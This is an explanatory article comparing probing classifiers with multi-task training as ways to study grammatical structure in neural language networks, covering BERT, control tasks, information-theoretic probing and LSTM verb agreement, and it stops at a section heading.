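# Multi-task training on linguistic structure as an alternative to probing

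## Two ways to look for grammar in a neural network

Neural networks that process language learn from text rather than from hand-written rules of grammar. A network that translates or answers questions still has to handle subjects far from their verbs and clauses inside other clauses. Researchers have therefore asked whether such networks learn to represent grammatical categories and sentence structure in the numbers they compute, and they have two main methods for finding out.

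The first method, probing, leaves the trained network unchanged. A researcher collects the network's internal states and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict grammatical labels from them. In multi-task training, the researcher trains the network itself to predict the labels, either alongside its main task or before it, and then looks for changes in its internal states and behaviour. Both methods need a collection of sentences with linguistic labels and a network that turns words into vectors.

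### From a sentence to vectors

A language network first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in a table of vectors, which are lists of numbers learned during training. The table gives "bank" the same vector whether the sentence is about rivers or money. The layers above the table mix in information from the surrounding words, so the vector for "bank" then differs from sentence to sentence. These layers form the encoder. An output layer on top of the encoder turns the finished vectors into an answer, such as a probability for each possible label.

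Older encoders are recurrent, meaning they read the sentence one word at a time and compute each state from the previous state and the current word. The most common type, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), adds a memory to the state, along with gates, which are small learned functions with values between 0 and 1. The gates set how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the new word to write into it and how much to pass on. The network can therefore retain information such as "the subject was plural" across many intervening words.

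The transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*, drops recurrence and processes all positions at once. Each layer computes three vectors for every word: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one word's query with another word's key gives a raw score for the pair. The layer divides the scores by the square root of the key length d, and a softmax function turns them into positive weights that sum to 1. The word's new vector is the sum of all the values under those weights:

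Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

One such set of queries, keys and values makes up an attention head. The original transformer ran eight heads in parallel in each layer and joined their results. A small feed-forward network then transformed each position separately. Attention alone does not account for word order, so the model also adds a vector that depends on position to each word's vector. Vaswani and colleagues looked at examples and remarked that many heads seemed to behave in ways related to the syntax and meaning of the sentence.

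Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built BERT at Google. It is a stack of transformer layers in which each word can draw on the words to its left and right. The smaller version has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million weights. The larger version has 24 layers with 16 heads each and 340 million weights.

BERT is trained in two stages. In pretraining, it sees only unlabelled text, about 800 million words from books and 2,500 million from Wikipedia. The procedure selects 15 percent of the tokens at random, hides most of them, and trains the network to predict the original tokens from the context on both sides. The network also learns to predict whether one passage followed another in the source. Pretraining is therefore already multi-task training, though neither task uses linguistic labels. In fine-tuning, a researcher adds a new output layer and trains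 the whole network, including the encoder, on labelled examples of a particular task. This takes at most a few hours on a single GPU.

### One sentence and its labels

Linguists describe a sentence at several levels, and each level has a standard task in which a program must produce the description. Collobert and Weston (2008), in *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing*, illustrate one of these tasks with the sentence "John ate the apple", which is short enough to illustrate the others too.

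| Task | John | ate | the | apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | proper noun | past-tense verb | determiner | singular noun |
| Supertagging | NP | (S\NP)/NP | NP/N | N |
| Dependency parsing (governing word) | ate | none (root) | apple | ate |
| Semantic role labelling | ARG0, the eater | predicate | ARG1 | ARG1, the thing eaten |
| Named entity recognition | person | none | none | none |

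A supertag is a much more detailed part-of-speech tag that shows what a word combines with. The supertag of "ate", (S\NP)/NP, marks a word that takes a noun phrase (NP) on its right and then another on its left to form a sentence (S). An intransitive verb such as "smile" gets S\NP, because it needs only the noun phrase on its left. Enguehard, Goldberg and Linzen (2017), in *Exploring the Syntactic Abilities of RNNs with Multi-task Learning*, counted 1,363 different supertags in a standard corpus of about 49,000 sentences. They call supertagging almost as difficult as parsing, since only a few parses remain possible once every word has its supertag.

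A dependency parse links each word to the word that governs it. In "John ate the apple", "the" depends on "apple" and "apple" depends on "ate". A constituency parse divides the same sentence into nested phrases, written (S (NP John) (VP ate (NP the apple))), where NP stands for noun phrase and VP for verb phrase. Semantic roles describe who did what to whom, which can differ from the syntactic roles. In "The apple was eaten by John", the apple is the subject, but John is still the eater. Named entity recognition finds names and classifies them as people, places, companies and so on.

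### Which weights move

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether BERT represents parts of speech. To build a probe, she freezes the pretrained weights, runs "John ate the apple" through the network and records the vector for "ate" at some layer. She pairs that vector with the label "verb" and repeats this for thousands of words. She then trains a classifier on the pairs and tests it on unseen sentences. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes the original network as f, its vectors at layer l as f_l(x), and the probe as a function g from those vectors to a property z. Training changes only g. A linear probe that sorts BERT's 768-number vectors into, say, 40 tags has about 31,000 weights of its own, and training it leaves the network's 110 million unchanged. Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023), in *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, say that a probe is meant to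 explain the network's representations, not enrich them.

Joint training can use the same sentence and label as probing, but the tagging layer sits on the encoder beside an output layer for the main task, and no weights are frozen. When the tagging layer mislabels "ate", the error signal corrects both that layer and the encoder. The encoder also receives the main task's error signal, so its weights settle at values that serve both tasks. Ruder (2017), in *An Overview of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, calls this design hard parameter sharing, in which all tasks use the same hidden layers but each has its own output layer. (In soft sharing, each task has its own network, and a penalty keeps the networks' weights close together.) Ruder traces hard sharing to Caruana's *Multitask Learning* (1993). Caruana attributed all the benefits of the method to the summing of the different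 tasks' error gradients at the shared layer.

A network can also learn the tasks one after the other. Enguehard and colleagues tried both arrangements with an LSTM. In the sequential one, they trained the network on one task, then used its word vectors and LSTM weights as the starting point for a second. Both phases update the encoder, but each uses only one task, and the second phase can undo some of what the network learned in the first.

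A good tagging score therefore means different things in the two methods. With a frozen encoder, it is evidence that the vectors already contained information about the tags, though the probe may have learned part of the task itself. A jointly trained encoder could have learned that information from the tags, so its score is little evidence of what it encoded beforehand, and the main interest is in what else the training changed.

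### Where the two methods came from

Multi-task training is the older of the two, and it began as a way to make networks more accurate. *Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) compared separate networks, one per task, with a single network that had one output per task and a shared hidden layer. In one experiment, the main task was to predict a steering direction from simulated images of a road. The shared network had eight additional outputs, including the positions of the road's edges and centre line. It was trained on the same images as the single-task networks, with only the extra labels added, but its steering error was 16 percent below that of the best single-task network and 28 percent below their average. Caruana's explanation was that the extra labels bias the network towards internal representations that are useful for more than one task.

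Another of his examples is closer to how linguists later used the idea. He wanted to predict a pneumonia patient's risk with the help of 35 laboratory results that doctors obtain only after admitting the patient to hospital. The prediction has to be made before then, so the results could not be inputs. Instead, he trained the network to predict them as additional outputs. Parse trees are much like these results, because they are available in annotated corpora but not in the text that a network processes in use.

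Collobert and Weston applied the approach to language on a larger scale. Their tasks included part-of-speech tagging, chunking (marking simple phrases), named entity recognition and semantic role labelling. They also included a language model, trained on Wikipedia to distinguish real stretches of text from ones with a random word in the middle. The networks for these tasks shared only the table of word vectors. Training cycled through the tasks, adjusting the weights on one random example at a time.

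With vectors of 50 numbers, the network that learned semantic roles alone mislabelled 17.33 percent of words. Adding part-of-speech tagging lowered the error to 16.57 percent, and adding tagging, chunking and named entities together lowered it to 16.36 percent. Adding only the language model, which used no linguistic labels, lowered it to 14.30 percent, so it helped more than the three labelled tasks combined. Collobert and Weston state that every combination beat role labelling alone, but with 15-number vectors, adding named entities raised the error slightly, from 16.54 to 16.67 percent. These results leave open how much explicit grammatical supervision can add once a network has learned from a great deal of raw text.

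Probing started from a different complaint, that the vectors were opaque. Belinkov names two 2015 studies, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, as perhaps the first of the kind. They trained classifiers on fixed word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) used a similar method on vectors that represent whole sentences, in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*. The title can mislead readers used to multi-task training, where an auxiliary task shapes the network, because the paper used its tasks only to examine finished vectors. The word "probe" owes much to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which proposed the tool to study what a network's intermediate layers contribute.

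The name "diagnostic classifier" comes from Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*. They trained recurrent networks on arithmetic spelled out in words and studied how the best one arrived at its answers. At the word "three" in "(five minus ((two minus three) plus seven))", a procedure that works out each bracket separately holds the value −1, while one that keeps a running total of the whole expression holds 6. They trained classifiers to predict each series of intermediate values from the network's states, and chose simple linear ones so that the classifiers would read out values already present rather than compute them. The predictions correlated with the running totals at 0.95 and with the bracket values at 0.52, and they concluded that the network roughly followed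 the running-total procedure.

### Two measures

Researchers usually score dependency parses by unlabeled attachment score (UAS), the percentage of words for which the system identifies the correct governing word, regardless of how it labels the relation. If a parser attaches "the" in "John ate the apple" to "ate" instead of "apple" but gets the other three words right, its UAS is 75 percent. Computing UAS requires a parser or classifier that outputs trees, so it always involves some training on labelled trees or a rule for extracting them.

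Minimal pairs test a language model without a trained classifier. A minimal pair consists of two nearly identical sentences of which only one is grammatical, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The model succeeds when it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing yields 50 percent. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) assembled 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs into a benchmark called BLiMP (Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs). The sets cover 12 phenomena, from agreement between subject and verb to restrictions on where a question word can come from ("Which bikes is John fixing?" against "Which is John fixing bikes?"). One reason for the format was that earlier tests required training a classifier on top of the model, and nobody could then tell how much of the result came from the encoder and how much from the classifier's training.

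Individual human judges agreed with BLiMP's labels 88.6 percent of the time, and the majority vote of 20 judges agreed 96.4 percent of the time. In 2019 the language model GPT-2 scored 81.5 percent and an LSTM scored 69.8. A model that knows only the statistics of five-word sequences scored 61.2, so a system can get that far above chance without any representation of structure. GPT-2's score also varied by phenomenon, with 89.0 percent on subject-verb agreement and 70.6 on the question-word restrictions.

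Warstadt and colleagues generated the sentences from templates, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that the results often lack structural variety and make little sense. Warstadt and colleagues had already acknowledged that some sentences were odd ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), but argued that both members of a pair are equally odd, so a difference in probability still reflects the grammar. This argument addresses the implausible meanings but not the lack of variety, which matters when a researcher wants to know whether a model's preference would hold in ordinary text.

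### Four questions

A result from either method can bear on four separate questions, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from mistaking an answer to one for an answer to another.

- **Is the property encoded?** Can a classifier recover, say, the governing word of "apple" from the network's vectors? Probes address this directly.
- **Where is it?** The information may be easy to read at one layer or attention head and hard to read at the next. Probes can compare layers, and multi-task training can attach the grammatical task to a chosen one.
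- **Does the network use it?** Belinkov counts the silence of ordinary probes on this point among their main limitations, because a vector can contain information that plays no part in the network's output. Training that strengthens or removes the property, followed by a test of behaviour, comes closer to an answer.
- **Could the network learn it?** A network may fail on complex sentences because its design cannot represent their structure, or because ordinary text gave it too little reason to do so. Enguehard and colleagues took up multi-task training to tell these two explanations apart, and a probe on a frozen network cannot do it, since the network never gets the chance to learn.

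## The same labels given to a frozen network and to a trainable one

Probing and joint training differ in which weights they can change, and this is easiest to see in their loss functions.

Write the encoder as f_θ, where θ stands for its weights, and the classifier as g_φ. For each word, the classifier gives every possible label a probability, and the loss ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. If it gives "verb" a probability of 1/4 for "ate" in "John ate the apple", the loss is 2 bits. At a probability of 1, the loss is zero. Probing minimises the sum of these losses over the classifier's weights only:

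minimise over φ: Σ ℓ(g_φ(f_θ(x)), z)

Here x is a word in its sentence and z is its linguistic label. The encoder's weights θ appear in the formula, but they are constants. Joint training adds a main task, with its own correct answers y and its own output layer h_ψ, and minimises over all three sets of weights:

minimise over θ, φ, ψ: Σ ℓ_main(h_ψ(f_θ(x)), y) + λ Σ ℓ(g_φ(f_θ(x)), z)

The number λ sets how much the auxiliary loss counts. At λ = 0, the encoder learns only from the main task, and as λ grows, the linguistic labels influence what it learns more. If a researcher blocks the auxiliary error signal before it reaches the encoder, the classifier is a probe, even though it is trained in the same run as the main task.

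*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), a probing study, freezes the encoder because a trainable one could rearrange its internal representations to suit the probing task. Joint training keeps the encoder trainable so that its representations will change in this way.

Leaving the main task aside, a trainable encoder can reach a label loss on the training sentences at least as low as that of a probe with the same classifier on the same layer, because it could always keep its pretrained weights. If it scores worse than the probe on new sentences, either the optimisation went badly or the network overfitted the training sentences.

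### What a high or low score supports

| | High score on the labels | Low score on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | This classifier can recover the labels from the vectors, perhaps by learning part of the task itself | This classifier did not find the labels at this layer |
| Jointly trained encoder | An encoder of this design can learn the labels from this much data | The design, the data, the optimisation or competition from the main task prevented it |

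A low probe score is weak evidence that a property is absent. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether test questions leaked into a model's training data, points out that a failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly readable where the probe was applied. A high score is hard to interpret without a comparison, because a large enough classifier can compute many properties from the words alone. Even a sound positive result does not show that the network uses the property.

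A low score in joint training is hard to interpret. To conclude that the design is at fault, a researcher has to show that the same encoder also fails with more labels, a larger λ and no main task.

### Random labels as a check on the probe

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. It introduced a second task with the same inputs and possible outputs as the linguistic one, but with arbitrary labels. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang drew one of 45 tags at random for each word in the vocabulary and gave every occurrence of the word that tag, so "apple" might always be tagged as a past-tense verb. Nothing in the language predicts these tags, so a probe can do well only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. It can only guess the tags of words that never occur in the training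 sentences.

For dependency parsing, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the true labels minus accuracy on the control labels. They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a bidirectional LSTM language model trained on 5.5 billion words.

| Task | Probe | True labels (%) | Control labels (%) | Selectivity |
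|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Governing word | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Governing word | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

(A bilinear probe scores each pair of words by combining their two vectors through a single learned matrix.)

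The probe with the large hidden layer was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe at part-of-speech tagging and 21.6 points more accurate at memorising arbitrary tags. Its high accuracy on real tags is therefore poor evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units lowered accuracy on the arbitrary tags by 12.2 points but barely lowered it on the real ones. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, also helped at the right setting. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not reliably help, although it was the most popular way to restrain probes.

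Choosing a probe is harder for parsing, because the probe with a hidden layer was 3.3 points better than the bilinear one at finding governing words, but it learned the arbitrary attachments even better than the real ones. Hewitt and Liang accept that some information about trees may not be available to a bilinear function, so researchers who always prefer the more selective probe could miss it. The selectivity figures for parsing and tagging are also not comparable, because memorising one of three attachment rules is a different problem from memorising one of 45 tags.

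The check only works if the arbitrary labels allow the same shortcut as the real ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examines states taken from different positions in a language model's written reasoning. A probe might score well on these states just by detecting the position, so the control labels depend on position instead of word. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies character counting in language models, argues that random labels do not suit its task at all, because a probe cannot solve it by memorising which label goes with which word.

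### Encoders with random weights

Control labels test the classifier. Running the same probe on an untrained encoder shows how much the encoder's training contributes. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, did this with LSTMs whose weights they drew at random between −0.1 and 0.1 and froze. They trained classifiers with 1,000 hidden units to predict part-of-speech tags and supertags from the LSTMs' states, using a corpus of about 50,000 sentences.

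The best of the trained encoders was a bidirectional language model trained on up to 63 million sentences. The untrained encoder came within 3 percentage points of it on parts of speech and within 8 points on supertags.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that an untrained LSTM encoder preserves the identity of nearby words well enough for a classifier to memorise which word combinations go with which tags. When they cut the classifier's training data to 1 percent, the untrained encoder fell below a baseline that gives every word its most frequent tag, which scored 62.3 percent on supertags at that data size. The best trained encoder lost only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags. They also trained classifiers to identify a neighbouring word from a single state, and the untrained encoder beat every trained one. The trained encoders' lead on grammatical tags therefore cannot come from retaining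 neighbouring words better.

Results from untrained networks also complicate claims about where a network stores grammar. Earlier work had found that the first layer of translation LSTMs gives better part-of-speech scores than the second. Zhang and Bowman found the same pattern in untrained networks, so it may come from the layered design rather than from training.

In a related test by Hewitt and Liang, a probe with a hidden layer reached 97.0 percent accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 97.1 percent on an untrained LSTM placed on top of ELMo's word vectors. On accuracy alone, the second layer seems to contribute nothing, but selectivity was 8.8 for ELMo's second layer and 1.6 for the untrained LSTM. This suggests that the probe relied more on memorised words when it read the untrained network.

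### Does a representation contain more than the sentence?

These checks assume that there is a difference between reading grammar out of a representation and learning the grammatical task from it. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, deny this. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which the vectors R reduce uncertainty about the label T:

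I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the vectors, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty after seeing them. In their English data, the uncertainty about a word's part-of-speech tag is 3.61 bits, and their best probe on a multilingual version of BERT left 0.23 bits. A probe's average loss is never lower than the true remaining uncertainty, so a better probe always gives a closer estimate. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however large, and there is no reason to penalise it for memorising.

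The argument's next step is that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the plain sentence does. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence S, and processing can lose information about the label T but never add any, so I(T; BERT(S)) ≤ I(T; S). Two different sentences will almost certainly produce different vectors, so with unlimited resources the sentence could be reconstructed from them. That reconstruction cannot add information either, so I(T; S) ≤ I(T; BERT(S)), and the two quantities are equal. A perfect probe would therefore reveal facts only about English, which threatens the whole project of using probes to study BERT.

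The proof assumes vectors of unlimited numerical precision, but it does not depend on what the encoder has learned. It applies even to an encoder with random weights, provided that different sentences still get different vectors, which fits the high scores of Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTMs. It also applies to a jointly trained encoder. Joint training cannot give the vectors more grammatical information than the sentence already contains, so it must change something other than the amount of that information.

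Pimentel and colleagues name ease of extraction as the remaining candidate. The sentence and the vectors both contain "the" and "apple", but the relation between the two words may take a lot of computation to work out from the sentence and very little from the vectors. They did not try to measure this, and they say counting a probe's layers would be too crude.

Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's vectors with fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. For part-of-speech tagging, BERT's vectors gave more information in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish they gave 0.13 bits less. This is impossible in theory, because each BERT vector determines which word it belongs to, and the word determines the fastText vector. It happened because the probes had limited training data, even though Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 of them for every estimate and kept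 the best. The estimates therefore mix the amount of information with the difficulty of extracting it. When the task was to name the grammatical relation between a word and its governing word, BERT's vectors gave more information in all eleven languages. The largest gain was in English, at 0.55 bits, or 12 percent of the total uncertainty.

They also object to the control tasks directly. Giving each word a single random tag makes "love" always a noun or always a verb, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging depend on context. They add that memorisation is part of knowing a language, since speakers have to learn the categories of individual words. This is fair as an account of linguistic competence, but Hewitt and Liang were asking a narrower question about how much of a score to credit to the probe and how much to the encoder, and mutual information does not separate the two.

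### Measuring the effort

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures the effort that accuracy leaves out. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the word vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. With a good classifier she needs few bits, because the length of the code for each label equals the classifier's loss on that label. The label for "ate" in the earlier example would take 2 bits. Bob needs the classifier to decode the message, so Alice has to send that too, and the description length is the total number of bits for the labels and the classifier.

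There are two ways to count the bits needed for the classifier. The variational code treats each weight as a range of plausible values. Weights that need an exact value take more bits than those that tolerate imprecision, so a simple rule takes few bits to send. With the online code, Alice never sends the classifier. She sends the first 0.1 percent of the labels without any model, at log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits each. She and Bob then train identical classifiers on those labels, use them to encode the labels up to 0.2 percent of the data, retrain on the larger set, and continue until all the labels have been sent. The code is shorter when a classifier learns quickly from the representation.

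Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The code lengths below come from the variational code, and the online code gave the same ranking.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, true tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Code, true tags (kilobits) | Code, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors without context) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
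| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

At layer 1, the probe's accuracies on real and random tags differ by less than 6 points, but the random tags need a code more than five times as long. At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags, because they depend only on the word while real tags depend on context, yet the real tags still have the shorter code. The oversized probe that failed the selectivity test is therefore informative once code length is taken into account, and its size doesn't have to be tuned by hand.

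Selectivity and code length disagree on one point, the ranking of layers 1 and 2. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 at layer 1 and 31.4 at layer 2, which seems to favour layer 2. But its accuracy on real tags fell by 0.6 points between the layers, while its accuracy on random tags fell by 6.0. Similarly, real tags need slightly shorter codes at layer 1, and random tags need much longer ones at layer 2. The higher selectivity at layer 2 thus comes mostly from words being harder to identify there. Code length more directly measures how easily a classifier can read parts of speech, though it too applies to a particular kind of classifier and doesn't measure how easily the network's own later layers can read them.

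### Why the objection is stronger against a trainable encoder

With a frozen network, a researcher can reduce the risk that a probe learns the task itself by making the probe small. This does not work in joint training, because the trainable encoder can memorise what a small classifier cannot. Training could write an arbitrary tag into each vector in BERT's token embedding table, and a linear layer could then read it out. A jointly trained network would probably do almost as well on random tags as on real ones, so its selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies, would be weak evidence of what it had encoded before.

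*Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (Kokot and Poelman, 2025) compares probes with a fine-tuned model. It reports selectivity only for the probes, on the grounds that selectivity means less when the entire network adapts to the labels.

Another control is to train a randomly initialized encoder on the same labels, which shows how much an encoder can learn from them without pretraining. Comparing learning curves makes this test more informative. If a pretrained encoder learns to tag from 400 sentences and an untrained one needs 40,000, pretraining supplied most of what the task requires, even if both reach the same final accuracy. This applies the reasoning behind the online code to a trainable network.

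A researcher can also withhold some words from the labelled data. Context and word endings help to predict the real tags of those words, but not random tags drawn separately for each word. Success on the withheld words would rule out pure memorisation, but it would not show whether the network learned the general rule during pretraining or from the new labels.

Random labels are useful again as a control in studies that measure performance on the main task. The researcher trains one network jointly on the main task and real tags, and another on the main task and random tags, with the same λ and number of training steps. If main-task performance improves equally in both, the gain comes from something like extra regularisation, not from the grammar in the labels. A third network, trained for as long on the main task alone, shows whether additional training would have been enough.

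A researcher can also freeze the network after joint training and probe it with control labels. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) did this with five image-and-text models trained with auxiliary losses. Probes for the correct answer had a selectivity above 25 points at the state from which each model produces its answer, but below 10 points at the intermediate vector that the model feeds back to itself. Such a test can locate information after training, but a matching probe from before training is needed to show whether the auxiliary loss put it there. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020) also found that scores on such probes can rise or fall even after fine-tuning on unrelated tasks.

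### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders on the same task

Several studies have given the same labels to a frozen encoder and to a trainable one. They fine-tune the trainable encoder on the linguistic task alone, which amounts to joint training without the main loss, so the comparison isolates the effect of updating the encoder's weights.

*Infusing Finetuning with Semantic Dependencies* (2020) compares a linear probe trained on frozen vectors from RoBERTa (a version of BERT with an improved pretraining procedure) with a full parser whose encoder is fine-tuned. The parser serves as a "ceiling", and the closer the probe comes to it, the more of the task the pretrained vectors already make accessible. But the parser also has hidden layers that the probe lacks, so the gap reflects both the trainable encoder and the stronger classifier.

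Kabra, Lecouteux and Coavoux (2026), in *When Can You Prune Your Network?*, separate these two effects. They mainly study speech parsing, but in one experiment they gave correct written transcripts to XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder with 559 million weights. They trained the same small parser with the encoder frozen and then trainable, each time with and without an LSTM between the encoder and the parser. The scores are labelled attachment scores, which count a word as correct only if both its governing word and the name of the relation are right.

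| Encoder | LSTM between encoder and parser | Naija (Nigerian Pidgin) | Slovenian | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | No | 51.5 | 40.9 | 44.8 |
| Frozen | Yes | 74.6 | 55.4 | 62.9 |
| Trainable | No | 83.9 | 71.3 | 72.0 |
| Trainable | Yes | 81.7 | 66.1 | 69.8 |

When the parser takes the encoder's vectors directly as input, freezing the encoder lowers scores by 27 to 32 points. Adding the LSTM recovers 71 percent of that loss in Naija, 48 percent in Slovenian and 67 percent in French. When the encoder is trainable, adding the LSTM lowers the scores.

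Kabra and colleagues describe the LSTM as bridging a gap between representations suited to pretraining and those suited to parsing. To support this, they measured similarity to the fine-tuned encoder's vectors, which for Naija was 17 percent for the frozen vectors and 44 percent for the LSTM's output. The scores are consistent with that account, but also with the LSTM, which has 16 million weights, having learned much of the parsing itself. The study did not run control labels or an untrained encoder, either of which would help distinguish the two explanations. It does show that a small parser's low score on frozen vectors can greatly understate what a larger parser can get from them.

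*Assessment of Pre-Trained Models Across Languages and Grammars* (2023), an earlier comparison across many treebanks, also found that a classifier can recover dependency structures from frozen vectors and that fine-tuning the whole network improves the results significantly. With frozen weights, multilingual BERT did better than XLM-RoBERTa, although XLM-RoBERTa usually does better in applications. A ranking of frozen encoders therefore does not reliably predict which will be most useful after training.

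Kokot and Poelman's results were much less uniform. Their task was to distinguish yes/no questions ("Is it raining?") from content questions ("Who left?"). They trained probes on each of the 12 layers of Glot500, an encoder for more than 500 languages, and then fine-tuned the whole encoder with the same kind of classifier. They also trained baselines that use only weighted counts of word pieces. The table gives accuracy in percent.

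| Language | Best word-count baseline | Best probe | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 97.4 | 85.7 | 74.1 |
| English | 83.6 | 97.3 | 91.8 |
| Finnish | 87.2 | 94.5 | 92.3 |
| Indonesian | 67.3 | 80.9 | 73.6 |
| Japanese | 64.1 | 82.6 | 88.0 |
| Korean | 73.6 | 76.4 | 91.1 |
| Russian | 86.4 | 97.3 | 96.4 |

The best probe beat fine-tuning in five languages but lost to it in Japanese and Korean. Some of these differences are too small to mean much. Each language had between 921 and 1,376 questions, and 15 percent of them were used for testing, so the gap in Russian is one or two questions. The gaps of 11.6 points in Arabic and 14.7 in Korean are more substantial. The comparison also favors the probes because each probe score is the best of 12 layers.

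Kokot and Poelman suggest that fine-tuning can disrupt information that pretraining had made available. The Arabic result is consistent with this, but overfitting could also explain it, since fine-tuning adjusted a whole encoder using fewer than a thousand training questions per language. In Arabic, the most useful clue is an explicit question particle, which is why simple word counts beat both neural methods. Probing each layer of the fine-tuned encoder would show whether the information had become harder to read or only the final classifier had failed.

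The probes and fine-tuned models also predicted six measures of sentence complexity, such as the depth of the dependency tree. Probes had the lowest error on depth, and fine-tuning had the lowest error on average dependency length. These results are weaker evidence about the two methods because each figure comes from the language on which that method did best. The dependency-length comparison, for example, is between a probe on Russian and a fine-tuned model on Finnish.

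The difference between the tasks may explain the contrast with parsing. Question type is a single yes-or-no decision that often depends on one word or ending, so it may already be easy to read from frozen vectors, leaving little for fine-tuning to add. A parser has to choose a governing word and a relation for every word in the sentence, and a frozen encoder has not been trained to arrange its vectors for that purpose.

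Probe scores can also help predict how well a model will do after fine-tuning on a different task. Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (*Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, 2022) collected probe accuracies on seven tasks, including tree depth, verb tense and the number of the subject, at each of 12 layers in 25 models. They used linear regression on these accuracies to predict each model's performance after fine-tuning on six language-understanding tasks. With three well-chosen probe scores, the prediction error was 42 to 81 percent lower than with three random numbers.

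Some of the links between probe scores and fine-tuned performance make linguistic sense. The subject-number scores alone cut the prediction error by 79 percent for a task that asks whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. For a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the same scores made the prediction 20 percent worse than random numbers did. The method also somewhat overstates how well probes predict performance, since Zhu and colleagues searched combinations of 84 scores for the best three and had only 25 models to predict. To make twenty of those models, they deliberately damaged copies of four models by training them on scrambled text. That damage could lower both probe scores and fine-tuned performance, even if the fine-tuned models don't rely on the grammatical properties that the probes measure.

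## Verb agreement learned together with grammatical tagging

An English present-tense verb takes its form from its subject, however many words stand between them. "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" has "are" because of "keys", even though "cabinet" is closer. Linguists call "cabinet" an agreement attractor because it stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number (singular or plural). A system that always makes the verb agree with the most recent noun gets most ordinary sentences right but fails on this one, so attractors help show whether a network follows sentence structure.

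In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) trained an LSTM with 50 units to predict a verb's number from the words before it, using 9 percent of about 1.35 million examples from Wikipedia. The LSTM was wrong in 0.83 percent of cases, but a network that saw only the common nouns was wrong in just 4.2 percent, because most sentences are easy. With four attractors between subject and verb, the full network's error rate rose to 17.6 percent and the noun-only network's to as much as 84 percent. Relative clauses also raised the full network's error rate. With one attractor, it was 3.2 percent when no relative clause intervened, 9.9 percent when one did, and 25 percent when the clause had no introductory word, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are".

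Linzen and colleagues also trained an LSTM as a language model, to predict each next word without number labels. They counted a prediction as correct when the right verb form received a higher probability than the wrong one. The model's error rate was 6.78 percent overall, and it did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. A Google language model with about a billion weights still had an error rate of 28.5 percent on sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that learning to predict words is not enough by itself to teach agreement to an LSTM, and recommended adding more direct supervision.

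The remaining errors could come from the LSTM's architecture, which has no built-in representation of nested clauses, or from too few attractors in ordinary text. Linzen and colleagues had some evidence for the second explanation. When they trained only on sentences with at least one noun between subject and verb, errors on single-attractor sentences fell from 4.1 to 3.0 percent, although the training set was much smaller. Enguehard and colleagues studied the same question by giving the LSTM grammatical labels from another task, supertagging.

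### One LSTM and two losses

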